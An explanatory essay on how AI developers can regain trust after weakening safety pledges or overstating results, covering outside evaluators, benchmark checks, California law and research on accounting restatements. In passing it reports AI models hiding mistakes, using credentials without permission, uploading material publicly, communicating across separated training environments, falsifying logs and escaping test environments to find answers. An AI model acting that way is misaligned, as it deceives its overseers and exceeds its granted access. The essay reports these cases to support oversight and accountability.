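On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

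The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of the February change, that Anthropic dropped its pledge so it would never have to slow down. Waiting six weeks was a real sacrifice for a company competing to have the best model, and nobody forced Anthropic to do it.

How much more the announced delay proves depends on whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying, which only Anthropic knows. If the training run was going to start late anyway, for example because the chips or the data weren't ready, Anthropic gave up nothing. Anthropic could remove this doubt by letting an outsider with access to its plans confirm the original start date and whether the hardware was available.

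The delay also ends on a set date, when given its purpose it should end only once security has improved. If training begins in January regardless, Anthropic will have shown that it can delay a run, but not that it will hold one until safety problems are fixed. Before it starts the run, it should publish what it wanted to fix and whether it succeeded.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Rivals haven't stopped either.

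This estimate measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much Anthropic gives up, so it doesn't show that Anthropic gave up little to send the signal. It supports part of Karnofsky's case, since a short pause by one company seems to change little. People exposed to the risks of AI are hardly safer because of the delay, even if they have learned something favourable about the company.

The delay also does not replace the promise. Outsiders could tell from the old pledge what Anthropic would do if its protections were not ready. In November the company made a choice that its policy allowed but did not require, and it could choose differently next time. The delay is evidence of good intentions, but Anthropic's critics had lost confidence in its word. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, people who had not been lied to regained trust after several fair rounds, and the delay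 is comparable to only one. People who believe that Anthropic deceived them may need many more, and some may never fully trust it again. They would learn more from seeing the company keep a specific, mundane promise when it would benefit from breaking it.

### How to withdraw a commitment

Some safety commitments are mistakes, and a developer that can never withdraw one will learn not to make commitments at all. A developer can withdraw or weaken a commitment without deceiving anyone if it does the following.

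A developer should give notice that it may change a safety promise before that promise starts to restrict it. It should announce the review once senior staff are seriously working on a replacement, rather than waiting for the board to approve the final text. A fixed notice period would help, for example 90 days between the announcement and the change, with the old promise in force until then. If a model reaches the threshold that triggers the promise during those 90 days, the developer must still keep the promise. The developer should also state how close its current models are to the threshold, so that readers can judge the timing.

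**A developer that withdraws a promise should call it a withdrawal.** It should quote the old promise in the first paragraph of its announcement and say that it no longer applies. Anthropic could have written: "In 2023 we promised to pause if our protections were not ready. We are withdrawing that promise. We still intend to pause in some cases, but you should not rely on our doing so." Words such as "update" or "living document" may be accurate, but a busy reader won't learn from them that a protection is gone. The developer should give all its reasons, including the embarrassing one that it could not do what it had promised.

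A developer that withdraws or weakens a safety commitment should list the groups to whom it cited the commitment, such as recruits, investors, customers and lawmakers, and write to them directly. It should ask them what they did because of the commitment, then publish a summary of their answers and a reply. Some of the harm can't be undone, but the developer could let an employee who joined because of the commitment leave on good terms, with no penalty for explaining why in public. If it told lawmakers that the commitment made a rule unnecessary, it should tell them that this argument no longer holds.

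**A replacement commitment should be one that outsiders can see fail.** Anthropic's new promises vary in how easily outsiders can check them. They can easily check whether it publishes a risk report at least every six months. Its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects is much harder to check, because Anthropic could meet it by starting almost anything. Another goal is to build a method for attacking its own safeguards that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. Outsiders could see whether Anthropic missed this goal if it set the measure and the date beforehand and let someone else count the results.

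A good replacement commitment specifies an action, a date, a judge outside the company and a consequence. A developer that can no longer promise to pause might instead promise: "By 30 June, an outside team will spend four weeks trying to steal a test copy of our model. We will publish its verdict within 14 days. If it succeeds, we will not start a larger training run until a second team has tried and failed." The developer may well fail this test. If it then publishes the verdict and holds back the training run, outsiders will have seen it keep a promise that delayed its own work.

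## Letting outsiders check the next claims

A developer needs less trust when outsiders can check more of its claims. When an outside team reports whether it managed to steal a test copy of a model, for example, readers only have to decide whether the team is competent and free to report what happened, not whether the developer is honest.

Suppose a reader believes that 60% of a developer's claims are true, and that an outside check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A claim that passes then has a 93% chance of being true, even if the reader's opinion of the developer hasn't improved. If the checker is lax and passes half of the false claims, the chance is only 74%. Checking therefore lets the reader rely much less on the developer's character and more on the checker's independence and skill.

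### Monitoring that a company volunteers for

*Restoring Trustworthiness after Adverse Events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) tested whether an organisation can regain trust by offering to let others monitor it and to accept a penalty if it misbehaves again. The researchers call this "hostage posting", after the old practice of handing over a hostage to guarantee a treaty. Participants trusted an organisation more when it had volunteered for monitoring and penalties, but the same measures raised trust much less when someone else had imposed them.

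Volunteering for monitoring is evidence of a company's honesty, because a company that intends to cheat again expects the monitor to catch it and so has more to lose by volunteering than an honest company does. Accepting imposed monitoring is not evidence of honesty, because honest and dishonest companies alike have to accept it.

However, the experiments measured participants' impressions of organisations based on descriptions. Imposed monitoring, like the governance rules that companies had to follow, can make claims just as reliable as voluntary monitoring can, even if it earns the company less credit.

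*The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) found that binding contracts can secure cooperation without building trust. In two laboratory experiments, people dealt repeatedly with a partner, some of them under binding contracts. Those under binding contracts cooperated, but they credited the cooperation to the contract rather than to their partner's character, and trust dropped when the contracts were no longer available. Non-binding agreements left more room for people to conclude that their partner had chosen to behave well.

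The two findings are consistent if we separate the decision to accept a control from behavior under it. The decision can be good evidence of character, but good behavior under the control is weaker evidence, because a dishonest party would also behave well. A developer may get some credit for inviting inspectors in, but three years of accurate scores under inspection won't justify ending the inspections.

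Developers should keep binding checks on claims that could cause serious harm, even if looser controls would make their good character easier to see. People exposed to a dangerous model need the safety claim to be true, and they gain little from admiring the developer. Trust in the developer's character can grow from conduct that no rule requires, such as correcting a flattering error that nobody else had noticed.

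### What audited controls did for company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forced American listed companies to accept more checking after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep false figures out of the accounts. For example, a rule might prevent one employee from both approving and recording a payment. Since late 2004, the auditors of larger companies have also had to give their own opinion on whether the controls work.

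*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) examined accruals, the amounts a company records before cash changes hands. Accruals involve estimates, so they are easy to get wrong or manipulate. Companies with weak controls had less reliable accruals, and accruals improved at companies whose auditors later confirmed that the weaknesses had been fixed. The second finding is more persuasive because it compares a company with its own past.

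The checks were expensive. The SEC's 2009 survey put the average yearly cost of complying with Section 404 at about $2.3 million for companies that needed the auditor's opinion. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies just above and below the size at which the requirements began to apply, and found that the rules led small companies to report earnings more conservatively but, on balance, lowered their market value.

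Congress later made the smallest companies' exemption from the auditor's opinion permanent. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they did not fix weak controls. The earnings figure is much less certain than the fee figure because it depends on estimating how many companies had weaknesses that no auditor looked for.

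For AI, this evidence favours checking how a developer produces its scores as well as the scores themselves. If the launch team can edit figures without approval, for example, every score could be affected, and rerunning one benchmark would check only one of them. The costs also suggest starting with the largest developers.

The main weakness of the accounting system is that the audited company pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings repeated.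 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. A central pool without repeat measurements might achieve much less. But the experiment is strong evidence that the same kind of auditor gives different answers under different terms, so the terms of AI evaluations are worth reading closely.

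### METR inside Anthropic

Most outside testing of AI models used to happen shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage is too late. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending questions to a model.

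Earlier arrangements also let the developer control what people could read. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Readers of such a report can't know whether the developer would have approved it if the result had been worse.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions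 within predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

The comparison with bank examiners makes Anthropic's arrangement with METR look stronger than it is. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, but Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to let METR stay.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of such access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find dangers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, which means much of it came before the October announcement. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, saw internal training measurements, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and it did not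 get the chance to.

The access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

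Anthropic's public wording was accurate, and according to the private report, the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But many readers would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below that factor, and no one could have corrected that impression using the public report alone.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

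That reason is believable, and this kind of evidence is an unusually hard case because the facts that would prove the speed-up may also show others how to achieve it. METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

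The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but outsiders still can't work through the reasoning themselves. A second evaluator could help by reading the same confidential evidence and reaching its own conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was weaker than a single report had made it look.

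#### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture and that, when announcing the arrangement, the company said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view.

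Accenture earns most of its money elsewhere, so it can afford to lose one client more easily than a small specialist could. But a large consulting firm may also want other business from AI developers. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A shared fund that every large developer pays into, with someone else assigning the evaluators, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat.

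### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the programme falls short of the pledge.

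The assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
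- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has been the most specific about its terms of access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, which is reasonable for security, but OpenAI could use this power to keep out a persistent critic.

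Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which seriously weakens the pilot. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased model, and the outside researchers who investigated it in August could publish their findings about that model. Under Transluce's terms, the public might never learn of the most important discovery.

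The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. This is a real safeguard if the committee is independent and willing to overrule executives, but people outside the company can't see whether it is.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the right to publicly explain the work's conditions and limits. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

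The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. It also lets the company keep an employee's warning out of the report, so readers should note how often OpenAI declines. One refusal among thirty requests might concern a trade secret, but ten refusals on the same subject would be hard to explain that way.

### External review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has a third arrangement, in the same policy that dropped the pledge to pause. Version 3.4, of July 2026, requires an outside reviewer to examine a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

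Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that requires a review, and that decision is the one that most needs reviewing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request a review is therefore the more important safeguard, provided the Trust uses it when the company would prefer that it did not.

METR reviewed parts of several reports before the duty applied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers one section of the February 2026 report, lists what METR received beyond the public text: five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and an appendix on how the two differed. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers can see what the reviewer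 objected to before the company responded.

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Review of Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more | The whole report, apart from what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and answers to some questions |
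| **Scope** | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a set task for each assessor | The reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions in one report |
| **Payment** | Anthropic provides workspace and equipment; METR took no fee for its inquiry at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | The policy sets no rule on fees, but bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic |
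| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what fits them | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information | Reviewers must keep confidential information out, and they assess Anthropic's own redactions |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, without a veto, and METR can disclose whether redactions mattered | Yes, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models and Apollo needs confirmation of what staff say | Yes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review |

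On these terms, METR's position at Anthropic offers the best chance of finding things out. The risk report's reviewer has more freedom to criticise but starts from a document that Anthropic's staff write. None of the three arrangements covers ordinary benchmark claims. A developer that lost trust over a false score could invite one of these teams to check the figures in its next launch announcement, which would require far less access than a study of hidden misbehaviour.

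### Publishing a model's misbehaviour

A developer can also publish unflattering evidence about its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting cases in which its models acted against their developers' intentions. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) describes the six cases released with it. Models had concealed mistakes, used credentials without permission, uploaded material to the public internet and communicated between training environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

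OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc. It now aims to publish cases before it has fully investigated or resolved them. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October.

Early publication would have helped with the Australian Medicare portal, where the injured party waited months for the news. Some early reports will be wrong, so each one needs a date and a record of later changes. A rising number of reports may mean that the models are behaving worse or that OpenAI is searching harder. Critics who treat every new report as proof of decline give other developers a reason to publish none.

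The main doubt is whether the list is complete, since OpenAI chooses what goes on it. Embedded assessors could test this without publishing any secrets. Suppose METR searches OpenAI's training records on its own and finds 20 serious cases, 15 of which OpenAI had already reported. The public list then probably covers about three quarters of such cases. If only four of the 20 were on the list, OpenAI either missed most of them or left them out, and METR could ask which. The estimate assumes the two searches are independent. If both rely on the same monitors, they will miss the same cases and the list will look more complete than it is.

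### Benchmarks that others run

Readers can rarely compare developers' scores because the developers choose different tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by reporting only the tests on which it does well. Agreeing beforehand to report a fixed list of tests, whatever the results, would prevent this selective reporting.

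*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers hand their internal tests to third parties, who would run them, keep the questions private and publish the results. It compares this with Euro NCAP, which has published crash test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps sell cars.

#### What a secret test can't prevent

If the questions are private, a developer can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, show that this closes only one of five ways in which a model can get an answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure:

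- The model saw the test question during training, perhaps reworded or translated, as happened with Soofi S. Keeping the questions secret prevents this.
- It saw the source from which someone wrote the question. A private medical test built from published case reports has this fault from the start.
- It learned how an event turned out, when the test asks it to predict that event.
- It has practised so many questions of the same pattern that it no longer needs to reason. Changing the names and numbers in a question can reveal this.
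- It finds the answer during the test, by searching the web, looking through leftover files or breaking out of the test environment.

The last problem arises in a particular run, not in the benchmark itself, so a benchmark's maker can't promise that future scores will be free of it. Whoever runs the test has to read the records of what the model did. Even those records may not be enough, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified small parts of theirs.

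Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders examine 41 documents that reported test results. Only 13% stated how much effort went into getting the model's best performance, and none dealt with all five problems. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied to a document, so the percentage is rough, but their disagreement doesn't easily explain why no document dealt with all five.

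Organizations that run private tests can have conflicts of interest too. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) warn about firms such as Scale AI that run private tests and have a financial stake in the companies they rank. Scale sold training data to leading developers while ranking their models, and Meta later hired its chief executive and bought a large share of the firm. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath test and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Whoever runs a private test should therefore disclose who paid for it and who has seen the questions.

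#### The exact model and harness

An outsider can repeat a result only if the developer names the exact model version, harness, reasoning effort and number of runs. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points because of the harness alone. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the same point in October, EconoTimes reports. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

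Outsiders don't have to rerun every test. Suppose an announcement contains 40 figures and five are false. An outsider who picks eight at random and reruns the tests behind them has a 69% chance of finding at least one false figure. The developer must not know beforehand which eight will be checked, or it will take special care over those. It also has to keep the tested version available, since nobody can rerun a test on a withdrawn model.

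#### LMArena's rules and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena changed its policies to make clear which model a score belongs to, but this did not solve the problem of selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

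Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every result is genuine. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The bias disappears if the site ranks the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice.

Large developers also got more data from the site. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 models with public weights together accounted for about 30%. A developer can use such data to tune a model to what the site's visitors like.

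LMArena disputed some of these figures. It rejected the proposal to publish scores for versions the public can't use, but it was open to changing how often each model appears in comparisons. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the argument about choosing the best of many results. Publishing only the number of versions a developer tried would address most of the criticism without revealing any unreleased model.

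#### Epoch AI's comparison of reported scores

Developers' own figures can be accurate. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 difficult science questions, with the results of its own tests of the same models:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
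| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison would have detected large exaggerations but not one of two or three points, because a difference had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, which would happen about 14% of the time if errors were equally likely in both directions. Without Mistral Large, whose score came from a third party, six of seven were higher, and the seven averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's.

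The test could also have been stricter. Epoch and the developers used the same 198 questions, so comparing their answers question by question would detect smaller exaggerations.

Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that a model has the ability its score implies. If a model saw the questions in training, Epoch's score will be inflated just as the developer's was. GPQA is also public and popular, so developers know that others will rerun it. Llama 4 Maverick passed this comparison even though its LMArena score came from another version. The results therefore support trusting reported scores on tests that outsiders routinely repeat, but they provide little evidence about scores on the many tests that only one developer uses.

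### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned some of developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The law defines large frontier developers as those that train the most computationally demanding models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

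The law also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. When large developers release a new model, they must report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks.

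The law has several limits that matter for rebuilding trust. It defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it does not cover an inflated mathematics score. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules in court, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

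The law also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law can therefore hold a company to a promise only until the company replaces it with a weaker one. It may also encourage vague frameworks, since a specific commitment is easier to violate.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under the law depended on how vague wording was interpreted. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

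OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Fortune reported at the time that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

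The complaint has not led to a published finding on whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's writers intended, but a company that interprets its own unclear rule in its favour after releasing a product gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next rule. OpenAI could have asked an outside reviewer to settle the meaning before the release, and published the answer. Because the attorney general has been silent, the public also can't tell whether the complaint failed or nobody examined it.

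#### Cases about overstated AI claims

American regulators have used older laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. The company settled without a fine.

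The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has brought cases over claims that more closely resemble a false benchmark score. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. The final order of August 2025 prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers.

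The Workado order would suit an AI developer that published a false score, because it covers future claims as well as past ones. But the companies in these cases were relatively small, their claims were far from the truth, and they all settled, so no court had to decide how misleading a benchmark comparison from a leading developer must be to break the law.

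## Judging when trust is warranted again

After a breach, a developer slowly builds a record of corrections, kept promises and passed checks, and a customer has to decide when that record is enough to rely on the developer's word again. Nobody has followed AI developers long enough to say how long this usually takes. Researchers have, however, tracked companies that restated their accounts, measuring how investors reacted to their later profits and how much interest banks charged them.

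### How long investors and lenders stay wary

After a company restates its financial statements, investors usually give its profit figures less weight, so its earnings response coefficient falls. Wilson's *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings* found that the coefficient was no longer significantly lower after an average of four quarters. Recovery took longer if the company had recorded revenue wrongly, or if its share price had dropped sharply when the restatement was announced.

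In *Is the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements Short-Lived?*, Chen, Cheng and Lo (2014) found a much longer decline in serious cases. They called a restatement material if it met any of the three conditions for an irregularity described earlier, such as an SEC investigation. The coefficient stayed low for nearly three years after material restatements, but for only one quarter after the others.

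Accounting Today's *Companies Lose Credibility for 3 Years after Material Earnings Restatements* reports that 343 of 1,208 restatements between January 1997 and June 2006 were material. Before these companies restated, a profit surprise worth 1% of the share price moved the price by about 3.3%. In the 11 quarters afterward, it moved the price by an average of 1.45%, or 56% less. The gap was widest in the first year and narrowest in the third.

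Investors doubted good news more than bad news. They were also more suspicious of profits that depended heavily on accruals, which are easier to manipulate than cash. Readers of AI launch pages could be similarly selective. If a developer once inflated a score, they have reason to doubt its next record score but little reason to doubt a result that makes its model look bad.

The two studies reach different results mainly because they grouped companies differently. An earlier version of the second study, *Is the decline in the information content of earnings following restatements temporary?* (2012), points out that previous research had mixed irregularities with other restatements. That research had also required data for the two quarters around the announcement, which cut the sample by about half. Mixing the cases can hide a large drop in one group. If 28% of companies have a coefficient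 56% below normal and the rest have recovered, the average is only 16% below normal, which a researcher could easily attribute to chance.

Wilson's later work also supports the longer estimate. In *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility*, Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2015) studied irregularities separately. The coefficient stayed low for six quarters when the restatement came soon after the misstated period and for 11 quarters when it came late. Among companies that replaced executives or auditors, those that had also restated quickly regained more credibility.

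Admitting accounting irregularities quickly helped companies regain credibility only after the American accounting reforms of 2002. Before then, credibility stayed low for a long time however quickly the company acted. Perhaps investors found a prompt admission more convincing once auditors and boards faced stricter rules. But Hirschey and colleagues also found that better-governed companies detected irregularities sooner, so investors may have been rewarding good governance rather than speed.

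The same problem affects the finding that replacing people speeds up recovery. In Chen and colleagues' study, companies that promptly replaced their chief executive and finance chief, their auditor or the chair of their audit committee had a reduced coefficient for at most four or five quarters. These companies may have been the best placed to recover anyway.

Lenders were less forgiving than investors. In *How Does Financial Misreporting Impact Borrower Reputation?*, Chava, Huang and Johnson report that companies that had deliberately misreported paid higher loan spreads than similar companies for at least six years, with no sign of decline. The spread, which is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, was 20% to 86% higher. On a $100 million loan with a spread that would otherwise be 2 percentage points, this adds $0.4 million to $1.7 million a year.

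About 88% of these companies took steps to repair their reputations, such as fixing weak controls or replacing the finance chief. *The Dynamics of Borrower Reputation Following Financial Misreporting* reports that even those that took several steps kept paying more for at least six years. This doesn't prove the steps were useless, because the companies with the worst problems may have taken the most steps.

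Lenders have good reason to stay wary longer than shareholders. A shareholder who believes a reported recovery gains if it is real and may lose money if it is false. A bank earns the same interest however well the borrower does but can lose the whole loan if the accounts hide a disaster, so even a small remaining chance of deception matters to it. A hospital that uses an AI model to check prescriptions is in a similar position, because it saves a little time if the developer's claims are true, but patients may die if they are false.

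These measures capture different things, and none of them directly shows whether a company's accounts have become more reliable:

| Measure | What it captures | Duration after deliberate misreporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings response coefficient | How far investors act on the next reported profit | About 6 to 11 quarters | Investors can be wrong about the accounts |
| Loan spread | What lenders charge for the risk of not getting their money back | At least six years | May include real financial weakness as well as distrust |
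| General reputation | What people think of the company as a whole | May not fall at all | A popular company can publish false figures |

The last row draws on the University of Arkansas' *Company Reputation Associated With Higher Quality of Financial Reporting, Study Finds*, in which accounting researcher Linda Myers explains that reporting failures do not necessarily damage a company's reputation. The coefficient can also mislead, since Chakravarthy and colleagues found that it improved even after companies courted customers and local communities.

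Three years is a reasonable estimate of how long investors doubt a company that has cheated. The right length of time depends on what the company does in those years and how much of it investors can see.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Investors and lenders react to false accounts because they can lose money by relying on them. They have much less reason to react when a company harms someone it does no business with. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in polluters' share value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they faced. The two were about equal, so there was little sign of a separate loss from damaged reputation.

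According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, share values fell by an average of 0.62%, while legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In earlier work on fraud, they had attributed more than 90% of the loss to reputation. The victims of fraud are investors, customers and suppliers, who can refuse to deal with the company again or demand better terms, while people living downstream from a factory usually can't.

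*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the original result and repeated the analysis with newer data. The average loss of reputation was again statistically insignificant, although one might expect public concern about the environment to make it larger.

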